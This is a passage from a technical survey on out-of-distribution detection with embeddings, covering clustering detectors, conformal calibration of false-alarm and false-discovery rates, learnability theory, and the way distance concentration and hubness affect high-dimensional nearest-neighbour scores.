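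After this step, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the new families was 0.85. Once FARM has collected 100 files from a new family, it retrains the encoder and rebuilds all the clusters, which raised the score to 0.94. Recall on the vobfus family rose from 0.45 to 0.98. New centres also prevent future alarms for similar inputs. That is useful when an analyst has identified the malware family, but in other systems using the method, a person should inspect each group before it counts as known.

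### Storage and speed

FARM stores 32 numbers for each centre, while a nearest-neighbour detector stores every reference embedding. Embeddings of the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet training images, with 2,048 numbers each at the usual four bytes per number, take up about 10.5 gigabytes. The hdbscan prediction code keeps all the original data in eight-byte numbers, which would double that.

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) uses two-byte numbers to save memory and suggests storing only a sample of the embeddings on larger datasets. Sampling can leave accuracy almost unchanged, as Sun and colleagues found when they kept 1% of the ImageNet embeddings. The 2026 paper also finds that the neighbour search adds significant time when the model is small and fast.

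*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) reports the opposite for a larger image encoder on a laptop processor, where computing the embedding took longer than finding its neighbours. That detector used an approximate search index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links the stored points in a layered graph. A search starts in a sparse top layer, moves repeatedly to the linked point closest to the input, and continues in the denser layers below, so it compares the input with only a small part of the reference set.

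Approximate search can miss a true neighbour and return a more distant one, so it can only overestimate the kNN distance. At a given threshold, these errors add false alarms but not missed detections. Setting the threshold with scores from the same index compensates for most of the overestimate.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses NNK-Means, which stores a small set of centres and scores an input against several of them together. It approximates the input's embedding as a weighted sum of nearby centres, with no negative weights, and uses the approximation error as the anomaly score.

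Suppose the centres are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and similarity is the ordinary dot product. Inputs at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are both 0.77 from the nearest centre, so k-means gives them the same score. NNK-Means reproduces the first input exactly, with a weight of 0.71 on each centre. It cannot reproduce the second because its weights cannot be negative, and a squared error of 0.5 remains. Accepting the first input is right if normal data fills the space between neighbouring centres. But if the centres belong to separate classes with empty space between them, the method will wrongly accept inputs that fall there.

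Gulati and colleagues compared detectors on embeddings of text from CLINC150 and 20 Newsgroups. CLINC150 contains requests to a virtual assistant, some of them outside its 150 known purposes. For 20 Newsgroups, they treated half the discussion topics as known and half as OOD.

| Detector | AUROC, CLINC150 | Time for the CLINC150 test | AUROC, 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 97.9% | 7.01 s | 81.4% |
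| k-means | 97.9% | 0.72 s | 81.9% |
| NNK-Means | 98.2% | 0.60 s | 81.0% |
| NNK-Means, one set of centres per class | 98.0% | 85.67 s | 82.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.8% | 0.64 s | 73.2% |

On CLINC150, NNK-Means stored 2,000 centres instead of 15,000 embeddings and ran more than eleven times as fast as the kNN distance. Plain k-means was nearly as fast and about as accurate, so most of the speedup comes from having fewer points to compare. The version with separate centres for each class was slow because the program processed the 150 classes one after another.

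Another variant removes centres that few training points use, so the operator doesn't have to fix their number in advance. On 20 Newsgroups with a quarter of the topics known, it kept fewer than 100 centres and did about as well as with 2,000. Some known-topic posts still get higher errors than unknown-topic ones, and no choice of centres can fix this. For example, a known-topic post offering beekeeping equipment for sale had an error of 0.44, while a post from an unknown electronics topic, offering a magazine for a dollar, had an error of 0.16.

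## Choosing the threshold: false alarms against missed outliers

Some normal newsgroup posts scored higher than some OOD posts, so any threshold low enough to catch those OOD posts also flags the normal ones. When scores overlap, the operator has to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer misses.

### Several settings, one trade-off

Lowering a score threshold catches more OOD inputs but also flags more normal ones. Shrinking DBSCAN's ε or raising its minPts does the same. With ε = 0.5, DBSCAN labels one of the nine points in the earlier example as noise when minPts is 3, four when it is 4, and all nine when it is 5. Raising k in a kNN detector with a fixed threshold also flags more inputs, because each additional neighbour is at least as far away as the one before it.

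Changing the threshold moves the cutoff without changing how the inputs are ranked, while changing k or minPts can also alter the ranking, and so the AUROC. It is therefore simpler to fix k first and then use the threshold to set the false-alarm rate.

A noise label depends on a threshold that usually hasn't been calibrated to a known false-alarm rate. The user picked ε at a bend in a plot, or HDBSCAN* picked a density level because the clusters there were stable. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) make the same criticism of anomaly scores in general, that if the threshold is chosen by intuition or by eye, the operator can't tell how often it will flag normal inputs.

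The share of noise in the reference set is a poor substitute for the false-alarm rate, because every reference point helped to form the clusters it is tested against. In the nine-point example, with ε = 0.5 and minPts = 4, DBSCAN puts the point at 1.0 in a cluster. If it clusters only the other eight points, the only core point left is 1.6, and a new input at 1.0 counts as noise because it is 0.6 away. Each of the other four clustered points would also count as noise if it were left out and tested as a new input, so leaving out each point in turn raises the noise share from four in nine to nine in nine. The gap is this large only because the cluster is tiny, but the noise share in the reference set also understates the false-alarm rate in larger sets.

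### When OOD inputs are rare

Suppose a detector screens 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. It catches 95% of the OOD inputs and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would be an excellent result on most benchmarks. It raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones (5% of the 99,900 normal inputs), so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

A stricter threshold might cut the false-alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 60%.

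| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95 | 4,995 | 5 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 60 | 999 | 40 | 5.7% |

The stricter setting triples the share of correct alarms, but a person checking them would still find about 17 normal inputs for every OOD one. For half the alarms to be correct at a 60% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.06%. The detector's FPR95, its false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate, is more than 80 times as high.

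The better setting depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one catches 35 more OOD inputs and adds 3,996 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 114 times as harmful as a false alarm. That could easily be true of a driving system that hands over control too late, but is unlikely for an app that sorts food photographs. The base rate matters as much as the relative harm. If 10% of the inputs were OOD, the looser setting would raise 9,500 correct alarms and 4,500 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be correct.

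### Calibrating with held-out normal data

An operator with enough normal data can set the false-alarm rate without knowing anything about the distribution of the scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, split the normal data in two. One part trains the detector, or serves as its reference set. The detector then scores the other part, the calibration set, and the operator compares each new input with those n scores:

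p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

This is the conformal p-value. A small p means few normal inputs look as strange as the new one. If the calibration set is the six ID scores from the earlier AUROC example (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9), an input scoring 0.7 has p = 2/7 ≈ 0.29, because only the 0.9 is at least as high. An input scoring 1.2 has p = 1/7 ≈ 0.14.

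Flagging every input with p ≤ α gives a false-alarm rate of at most α if the calibration inputs and a new normal input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. The new input is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 99 calibration scores and α = 5%, the detector flags an input that ranks among the top five of 100, which happens to a normal input 5% of the time. This bound holds regardless of how the detector works, but a bad detector catches few OOD inputs.

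The procedure also works with clustering. The operator runs DBSCAN on one part of the normal data, measures the distance from each calibration input to its nearest core point, and uses those distances to set the acceptance radius for new inputs. With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the detector should flag any input farther from its nearest core point than the 50th largest calibration distance. This radius can differ from the ε used to build the clusters.

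The calibration inputs must stay out of the reference set. Otherwise each one's nearest neighbour is itself, at distance zero, so with k = 1 all the calibration scores are zero and practically every new input looks more anomalous than all of them. The scoring rule must also stay fixed once calibration begins. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several detectors, including COF, a relative of LOF, fail this condition in PyOD, a widely used library of anomaly detectors. LOF works with their software. A system that re-clusters after every input also fails the condition, because its calibration scores came from an older clustering.

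The false-alarm rate is an average over all normal inputs, so it can hide a high rate in one class. If ten classes are equally common, and nine have a false-alarm rate of 1% while the tenth has 41%, the average is 5%. Calibrating each cluster separately would make the rates more equal, but it also divides the calibration data, which leaves fewer examples for setting each threshold and makes it less reliable.

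With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector calibrated on six scores can never flag anything at α = 5%. It needs at least 19 scores to flag an input at that level, 99 at α = 1%, and 999 at α = 0.1%. When normal data is scarce, cross-validation can help. It fits the detector several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data to score, so every input is used for both fitting and calibration. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the guarantees for such methods are weaker than for a single split into separate fitting and calibration sets.

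### What one calibration set guarantees

The guarantee for conformal p-values holds on average over both calibration sets and new inputs. An operator has only one calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually few high scores, the threshold will be too low for as long as it is in use.

If the scores have no ties, the true false-alarm rate varies across random calibration sets exactly as a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 100 calibration scores and a target of 10%, about 5.5% of calibration sets give a true rate above 15%. With 1,000 scores and a target of 5%, the true rate will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%. The spread relative to the target shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(nα), so low targets need far more data. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 calibration scores and a target of 1%, a true rate above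 1.5% is quite possible.

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) uses the Beta distribution to find the loosest cutoff that keeps the false-alarm rate below α with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the detector may flag an input only if at most one of 100 calibration scores is as high. A cutoff that controls the false-alarm rate only on average would allow four. With 1,000 calibration scores, the limits are 40 and 49, so the stricter guarantee makes a much smaller relative difference.

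Their cutoff is for a single target rate chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues instead adjust the p-values so that, with probability 1 − δ, they are valid at every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration scores and δ = 10%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The detector therefore misses some OOD inputs that it would have caught with the unadjusted values.

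These guarantees no longer hold if normal data changes after calibration, as with the yellowing camera lens, because new inputs are then not exchangeable with the old ones. If only the frequencies of different kinds of normal input change, weighting the calibration scores can correct for it. According to Hennhöfer and colleagues, this requires the calibration set to cover every kind of normal input that now arrives, and the quality of the correction depends on how well the weights are estimated.

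A stream of p-values can also reveal a change in the input distribution. One method starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p after each input, where p is that input's p-value. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, and one of 0.01 multiplies it by five, so three of the latter in a row raise it from 1 to 125. If nothing has changed, the probability that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This bound requires each p-value to be valid given everything seen before it, which comparing each input with one fixed calibration set doesn't strictly ensure.

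### Controlling the share of false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate produced 4,995 false alarms in the base-rate example because the detector tested each input separately. An analyst with limited time may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works on a batch of m inputs. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Suppose the batch has ten inputs, α is 10%, and the five smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.015, 0.035, 0.038 and 0.20. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure flags the first four inputs because the fourth p-value is within its limit, even though the third is above its limit.

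Conformal p-values are not independent, because they share a calibration set. An unlucky set makes all of them too small together. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α despite this dependence. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues on space shuttle sensor data, the detector used 1,000 calibration scores and a target rate of 20%. It caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

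Other ways of combining p-values do fail, including Fisher's test, which adds up their logarithms and is commonly used to check whether a batch contains any OOD input. Bates and colleagues showed that with large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a Fisher test set to a 5% false-alarm rate raises a false alarm on 20.5% of entirely normal batches. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 71%. Bates and colleagues also derived a correction.

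When OOD inputs are rare, the calibration set needs to be large. In the batch of 100,000 with 100 OOD inputs, a target false discovery rate of 10% requires the k-th smallest p-value to be at most k/1,000,000. With 1,000 calibration scores, no p-value can be below about 0.001, so the procedure must flag at least 1,000 inputs or none. Even a detector that scored every OOD input above every normal one would almost certainly flag nothing. With 9,999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, and 100 inputs with that p-value are enough. The same detector would then flag all 100 OOD inputs and about ten normal ones. The calibration set size needed is inversely proportional to both the target false discovery rate and the number of OOD inputs.

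The false discovery rate is again an average, and the share of false alarms in one batch can be much higher. Changing α after seeing the results, for instance because 5% gave too few alarms, also voids the guarantee. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems with a limit on the number of false alarms that holds at all thresholds simultaneously, so the analyst can try several and then pick one. Ranks of exchangeable scores have the same distribution whatever the data, so simulating them shows how many normal inputs are likely to fall below each p-value. If the limit at some threshold is 12 with 90% confidence, and the detector flags 60 inputs there, then at most 20% of those alarms are false, with the same confidence.

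Sometimes the operator also knows which inputs are more likely to be anomalous, for example because attacks on a network cluster in certain hours. Giving those inputs more weight breaks the symmetry that ordinary conformal p-values need. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) restores it by pairing each test input with a stored normal one and giving both the same weight. The number of pairs in which the normal input looks more anomalous than the test input then estimates the number of false alarms. The method needs one extra normal input per test input, on top of the calibration set.

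### Testing DBSCAN's own noise points

Sometimes there is no separate normal data, only one dataset in which DBSCAN has marked some points as noise. An analyst might then test whether each noise point really differs from the rest. An ordinary test on the same data produces far too many false positives, because DBSCAN marked those points for being far from the others.

If 100 numbers are drawn from the same normal distribution, each has a 5% chance of lying more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. DBSCAN tends to pick out these extreme points, but an ordinary test assumes the analyst chose the point before seeing the data.

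Nguyen, Duong and Vo (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Clustering-based Anomaly Detection*, correct this with SI-CLAD, which uses selective inference to compare a result only with the results that would have led to the same test. SI-CLAD measures how far a noise point is from the mean of the non-noise points. It then shifts the data along a line that increases or decreases this distance, reruns DBSCAN along the way, and records the stretches where DBSCAN returns the same noise points. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one, given that the distance falls within those stretches.

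For example, suppose DBSCAN returns this set of noise points only when the distance exceeds 2.4 standard deviations, and the observed distance is 2.5. The ordinary p-value is 0.0124, which looks like strong evidence, but the selective p-value is 0.0124/0.0164 = 0.76, because most distances above 2.4 are also above 2.5. A point at 4 standard deviations would have a selective p-value of 0.004.

Nguyen and colleagues tested SI-CLAD on synthetic datasets of 50 to 200 points, in one dimension and in five. When the data contained no real anomalies, SI-CLAD kept the false-positive rate below the 5% target, but the ordinary test did not. A Bonferroni correction for every possible set of noise points also kept the rate below the target, but it detected fewer of the anomalies planted in other datasets than SI-CLAD did. SI-CLAD detected fewer planted anomalies as the correlation between features increased.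 The team also ran SI-CLAD on 200 records from each of three real datasets with 13 to 20 features, but only compared its p-values with those of a simpler version that conditions on more than necessary. SI-CLAD's p-values tended to be smaller, which suggests that it detects more anomalies.

The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian, with a covariance that is known or estimated from independent data. It also assumes Euclidean distance and values of ε and minPts that the analyst fixed in advance. Choosing ε from the bend in a k-distance graph violates the last assumption, although Nguyen and colleagues say the method could be extended to some data-driven choices.

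A bigger obstacle for embeddings is that SI-CLAD tests whether a point's true position differs from the average position of the remaining points. If the reference set contains cats and trucks, that average lies somewhere between them, so an ordinary cat differs from it. A low p-value for that cat would be correct but useless for OOD detection. A held-out calibration set avoids both difficulties because its inputs were not used to form the clusters and it requires no model of the data.

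### Calibration data that contain outliers

A large collection of supposedly normal data usually contains some OOD inputs. If the detector works reasonably well, these get high scores and push the threshold up, so false alarms become rarer than intended and misses become more common.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs are OOD and score higher than all the normal ones. At α = 5%, the threshold is the 50th highest score. The top 30 are OOD, so this is the 20th highest of the 970 normal scores, and the true false-alarm rate is about 2%. At α = 1%, the threshold is the tenth highest score, which belongs to an OOD input, so the detector would miss most new OOD inputs of the same kind.

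*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured this on ResNet-18 embeddings. CIFAR-10 images served as the normal data, and the OOD images came from six other collections, including handwritten digits, textures and CIFAR-100. The table gives average results for a target false-alarm rate of 1%, with detection rates relative to those obtained with the uncleaned calibration set. The three figures in each cell are for data with 1%, 3% and 5% OOD images.

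| Calibration set | False-alarm rate | Relative detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| All OOD images removed | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |
| Highest scores removed unchecked | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| 50 highest scores checked by hand | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |

With 5% contamination, the detector caught about half as many OOD images as with clean calibration data. Deleting the highest scores without looking at them is worse than doing nothing if the false-alarm rate matters, because it removes unusual normal images along with the OOD ones and the threshold falls too far. At the highest contamination level, the extra detections in that row come with more than three times the intended number of false alarms.

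Checking only the 50 highest-scoring images by hand and deleting the OOD ones recovered most of the loss. Bashari and colleagues also tried labeling 50 randomly chosen images to make a small clean calibration set. They detected no outliers using this set, because with at most 50 scores the smallest possible p-value is about 2%, twice the target.

Contamination is harmless to the false-alarm rate only if OOD inputs tend to score higher than normal ones. If the encoder places the contaminating inputs in dense regions, their low scores lower the threshold, and false alarms can exceed the target.

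### Why normal data cannot bound the miss rate

Calibration on normal data limits false alarms because new normal inputs resemble the calibration inputs, but it does not measure how many OOD inputs the detector misses. A detector that assigned scores at random would meet a 5% false-alarm target and miss 95% of OOD inputs.

The miss rate of a real detector depends on which OOD inputs it receives. Reehorst and Schniter trained detectors on CIFAR-10 and compared them at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector with the best average performance caught 99.3% of house-number photographs but only 54.3% of CIFAR-100 images. More CIFAR-10 data would not have helped an operator predict which of these rates to expect. An operator could estimate the miss rate from a labelled sample of OOD inputs, but only for inputs of that kind.

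*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies what OOD detection can achieve in principle. It calls OOD detection learnable if some algorithm that sees only ID data gets as close as desired to the best achievable error rate as its sample grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

If the ID and OOD distributions can be any pair, detection is not learnable, because the two can overlap. Suppose ID inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2 on a line, and OOD inputs from 1 to 3. An input between 1 and 2 could be either. Flagging all inputs in that range causes false alarms on half of the ID inputs, and accepting them misses half of the OOD inputs. The better choice depends on how common OOD inputs are, and ID data doesn't contain that information.

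Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable when the distributions don't overlap. Under mild conditions, this happens if the algorithm chooses from a family of classifiers of limited complexity (finite VC dimension). They found that detection is learnable in other cases, such as when there are finitely many possible inputs and the classifier is a suitable neural network. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". A later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the theory to ranking measures such as AUROC.

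Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked which extra assumptions make the problem solvable. They first strengthened the negative result by showing that it is not enough to know only that ID and OOD inputs never overlap, even with no restriction on the classifiers and no limit set in advance on the number of samples. Any finite sample leaves gaps, and an OOD distribution could lie inside them.

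This difficulty disappears if ID and OOD inputs are always more than a known distance τ apart. A detector can then accept every input within τ of a stored ID example and flag the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as the stored examples cover more of the ID region. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and threshold τ, so the theory supports the methods described here, provided τ is known.

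| Assumption about ID and OOD inputs | Learnable from ID data? | Can the sample size be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| More than τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and ID inputs have a density on a region without holes or dents | Yes | No |

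These theorems concern the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data is easier. They also note that a suitably trained encoder can create the necessary separation in its embedding space. But an operator with only ID data cannot measure τ, and the number of examples needed for a reference set with no gaps wider than τ can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

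## Distances and density in high-dimensional embeddings

Density-based detectors rely on some points being clearly closer together than others. In the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50 embedding, purely random points would all be about equally far apart, so a sparse region would be hard to tell from a dense one. The problem may be smaller in real embeddings, which are not purely random.

### Why distances concentrate

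Suppose the d coordinates of two points X and Y are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. In each coordinate, the difference between them is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. The squared distance is the sum of d such squares, so it has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d).

The distance itself is the square root of this sum. Near 2d, the square root rises with slope 1/(2√(2d)), so for large d

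mean distance ≈ √(2d)

standard deviation ≈ √(8d) / (2√(2d)) = 1.

The mean keeps growing with the dimension, but the spread does not.

| Dimensions | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.95 | 42% |
| 300 | 24.5 | 1.0 | 4.1% |
| 2,048 | 64.0 | 1.0 | 1.6% |

In 300 dimensions, about 95% of distances between pairs of points drawn from a standard normal distribution lie between 22.5 and 26.5. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, computed 10,000 such distances and found none below 20. According to Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, the mean distance grows as √d and the variance approaches a constant whenever the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, whether or not they are normal.

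Kevin Beyer and colleagues published a general version of this result in 1999. Let D_min and D_max be the distances from a query to the nearest and farthest of n random points. As Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) put it in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, the contrast

(D_max − D_min) / D_min

tends to zero as the dimension grows. The result has a condition, which is that the variance of the distance divided by its squared mean must also tend to zero. For the Gaussian points this ratio is 1/(2d), so the condition holds. Robert Durrant and Ata Kabán later proved a converse, which Nielsen and colleagues use: if the ratio does not tend to zero, distances do not concentrate.

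When distances do concentrate, every point still has a nearest neighbour, but a little noise can change which point that is. Ghosal and colleagues illustrate how sparse such a space is with 50,000 points spread evenly over a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube expected to hold ten of them needs sides of length 0.9958, so a point's "neighbourhood" covers nearly the full range of every coordinate.

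### Clusters and intrinsic dimension

Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning*, call this result "entirely irrelevant" to well-posed clustering problems, because its condition fails when the data form well-separated clusters. To see why in the Gaussian calculation, suppose the centres of two clusters differ by 0.5 in every coordinate. Two points in the same cluster are still about √(2d) apart, but two points in different clusters are about √(2.25d) apart. The gap is 0.086√d, while the spread around each distance stays near 1. In 100 dimensions the gap is 0.9, too small to separate the clusters reliably, but in 1,000 dimensions it is 2.7. Extra dimensions make these clusters easier to tell apart because their centres differ in each new coordinate.

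Herrmann and colleagues ran DBSCAN on data of this kind, with three clusters of 500 points each. They tuned ε on one sample and applied it to 50 others, obtaining a mean adjusted Rand index of 0.00 in 100 dimensions and 0.55 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 uninformative coordinates to a three-dimensional dataset had the opposite effect, lowering the mean index from 0.84 to 0.37.

Even the 1,000-dimensional result would make a poor detector, because DBSCAN finds the clusters but labels many of their members as noise. The tuned ε was 42.64, with minPts = 5. By the Gaussian formulas, a point at the typical distance from its cluster's centre has about four other members within ε, barely enough to make it a core point. A point two standard deviations farther out usually has none, so DBSCAN labels it noise.

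The second reason contrast survives is that the coordinates of an embedding are not independent. Angiulli notes that results for independent coordinates also apply to real data if one replaces the number of coordinates with the intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed to represent the data. If 2,048 coordinates depended on only 20 independent quantities, the spread of the distances would be roughly 16% of their mean instead of 1.6%.

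### Measurements on real embeddings

Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, tested whether distances collapse onto a single value in embeddings of driving scenes, and found that they did not. Their detector has to find unfamiliar objects within an image, so it scores each small patch separately, by the average distance from its embedding to the three nearest of 100,000 stored embeddings. These distances separated familiar patches from unfamiliar ones better than a score computed from the network's class outputs.

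The advantage of the neighbour distance over the output-based score depended on the encoder. The comparison used RoadAnomaly, a set of photographs with animals and other unexpected objects on roads, and average precision, which averages the share of correct alarms over different thresholds. With a vision transformer (ViT), the neighbour distance reached 79.5% and the output-based score 56.4%. With ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, the figures were 27.8% and 28.6%.

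Galesso and colleagues then retrained two encoders with embeddings of different sizes. Detection with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, improved when they reduced the embedding below its default of 384 dimensions, while the ViT worked best at 384. So the number of dimensions alone does not determine whether neighbour distances work. Part of the difference seems to come from how a transformer computes its features in separate groups, called heads. Splitting ConvNeXt's features into three independent groups, while keeping the total at 384, also improved detection. They conclude that high dimension harms nearest-neighbour detection, but not catastrophically.

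Nielsen and colleagues ran 50,000 short text fragments from each of three collections through five language models with about seven or eight billion parameters, and measured distances between the final vectors. In every model, none of the distances were near zero, though they were more spread out than in the Gaussian example. With the Pythia model and fragments from books, all distances exceeded 15 and only two were below 20. However, distances between the vectors that represent single vocabulary items extended down to zero in three of the five models.

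Ghosal and colleagues tried to reduce the problem during training. They first derived a limit on how well the kNN distance can recover the difference in density between ID and OOD regions. The error term in this limit grows with

(k/N)^(1/m) + 1/√k,

where N is the number of stored embeddings and m their dimension. With k = 50 and N = 50,000, the first part is 0.03 for m = 2, 0.50 for m = 10 and 0.98 for m = 300. It is a bound, so the actual error can be much smaller.

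Subspace Nearest Neighbor trains the classifier to rely on fewer features at a time. A standard classifier scores a class by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding all the products. Subspace Nearest Neighbor adds only the s largest products. If the products are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1 and s is 2, the score is 5 instead of 4.5. The subset of features can differ for each class and each image. After training, the detector scales the embeddings to length 1 and computes the ordinary kNN distance.

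| Normal data and OOD images | FPR95, standard training | FPR95, subspace training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, average over OOD sets | 47.2% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 58.3% | 50.1% |

Subspace training did not reduce classification accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 75.6% compared with 75.1% without it. A subset of intermediate size worked best, since a very small one loses information that separates ID from OOD inputs. The improvement is consistent with high dimension hurting the detector, but does not prove it. Subspace training also produces a different encoder, whose features may be better for OOD detection, and it requires retraining the classifier.

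### Hubs and antihubs

High dimensionality also changes how often points appear in each other's k-nearest-neighbour lists. A point appears in k lists on average, and in low dimensions most points are close to that average. In high dimensions, a few points, called hubs, appear in a great many lists, while a large number, called antihubs, appear in none.

*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains this with Gaussian points. Two independent vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between them is close to the sum of their squared lengths. In 300 dimensions, the squared length has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of about 24.5. A point two standard deviations below the mean has a squared length of 251, which puts it √(251 + 300) = 23.5 from a typical point. A point two standard deviations above the mean is 25.5 away. Typical points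 are 24.5 from one another, with a spread of 1. Because the inner point is closer by 1 to all the others, it appears in many nearest-neighbour lists, while the outer point appears in nearly none.

Deleting the hubs does not help, because the next most central points take their place, and collecting more data does not help either. Hubs form because density varies from place to place, so a point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on its denser side. When points are spread evenly over a sphere, no side is denser, so hubs do not form even in high dimensions. Scaling embeddings to length 1 also places them on a sphere, but unevenly. Across the datasets and encoders that Salvy and colleagues tested, this scaling reduced the average share of antihubs from 20% to 12%.

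They measured the share of images that appear in no other image's list of five nearest neighbours, for four encoders and four datasets.

| Encoder | Dimensions | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Faces (FFHQ) | Bedrooms (LSUN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 10% | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Inceptionv3 | 2,048 | 20% | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 20% | 21% | 23% | 31% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 20% | 24% | 26% | 23% |

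If each image picked its five neighbours at random, about e⁻⁵ = 0.7% of images would appear in no list. The lowest share in the table, for ImageNet with DINOv2, is about 15 times as high. For that same dataset and model, the 1% of images that appear most often are in more than four times as many lists as the average image.

This is a serious problem for in-degree scores, which treat points with no incoming edges as the most anomalous. On ImageNet with DINOv2, such a detector would give one in ten normal images its most anomalous score. The operator cannot set a stricter threshold, because no in-degree is lower than zero, so the detector cannot reach a false-alarm rate of 5% unless it breaks ties at random. Mutual kNN graphs have the same defect, because a point that is in no other point's neighbour list has no mutual neighbours, and so every antihub forms a component by itself.

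Hubs can also make a neighbour list misleading. In the language models, Nielsen and colleagues found hubs among the nearest neighbours of text fragments with unrelated meanings, so a hub at the top of an input's list is weak evidence that the input resembles the hub.

The kNN distance can also fail by accepting inputs from a region where normal inputs almost never occur. In the Gaussian example, the centre of the distribution is √300 = 17.3 from a typical point, while typical points are 24.5 from one another. An input exactly at the centre therefore gets a lower anomaly score than practically any normal input, even though nearly all normal inputs lie in a thin shell about 17.3 away from it. A detector that estimates density perfectly would accept this input too, because density is highest at the centre. However, the region around the centre has so little volume that it contains almost no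 probability. A related effect may explain why Sun and colleagues had to scale their ImageNet embeddings to length 1.

Salvy and colleagues remove hubs by rescaling distances. If μ(x) is the average distance from x to its K nearest neighbours, and μ̄ is the mean of these averages over the dataset, one step replaces d(x, y) with

d(x, y) · μ̄ / √(μ(x) · μ(y)).

This step pushes points in crowded regions apart and pulls isolated points closer. Repeating it until every point has the same average neighbour distance reduced the share of antihubs to almost zero in all 17 combinations of dataset and encoder.

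Careless use of the correction on a new input would remove the difference a detector is meant to measure. If normal points are on average 1 from their neighbours and an input is 3 from its own, the rescaling divides the input's distances by 3 and makes it look normal. Salvy and colleagues therefore compare the input's scaling factor with those of its neighbours, at two values of K. They reject the input if the discrepancy at either value is larger than for 95% of the reference points. This check in effect compares local densities, much like LOF. They designed it to judge the realism of generated images, and on CIFAR-10 with DINOv3 it raised the correlation between their realism score and human judgements from 0.82 to 0.95. That suggests the corrected neighbourhoods are more meaningful, but it does not test OOD detection.

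### When the scores themselves concentrate

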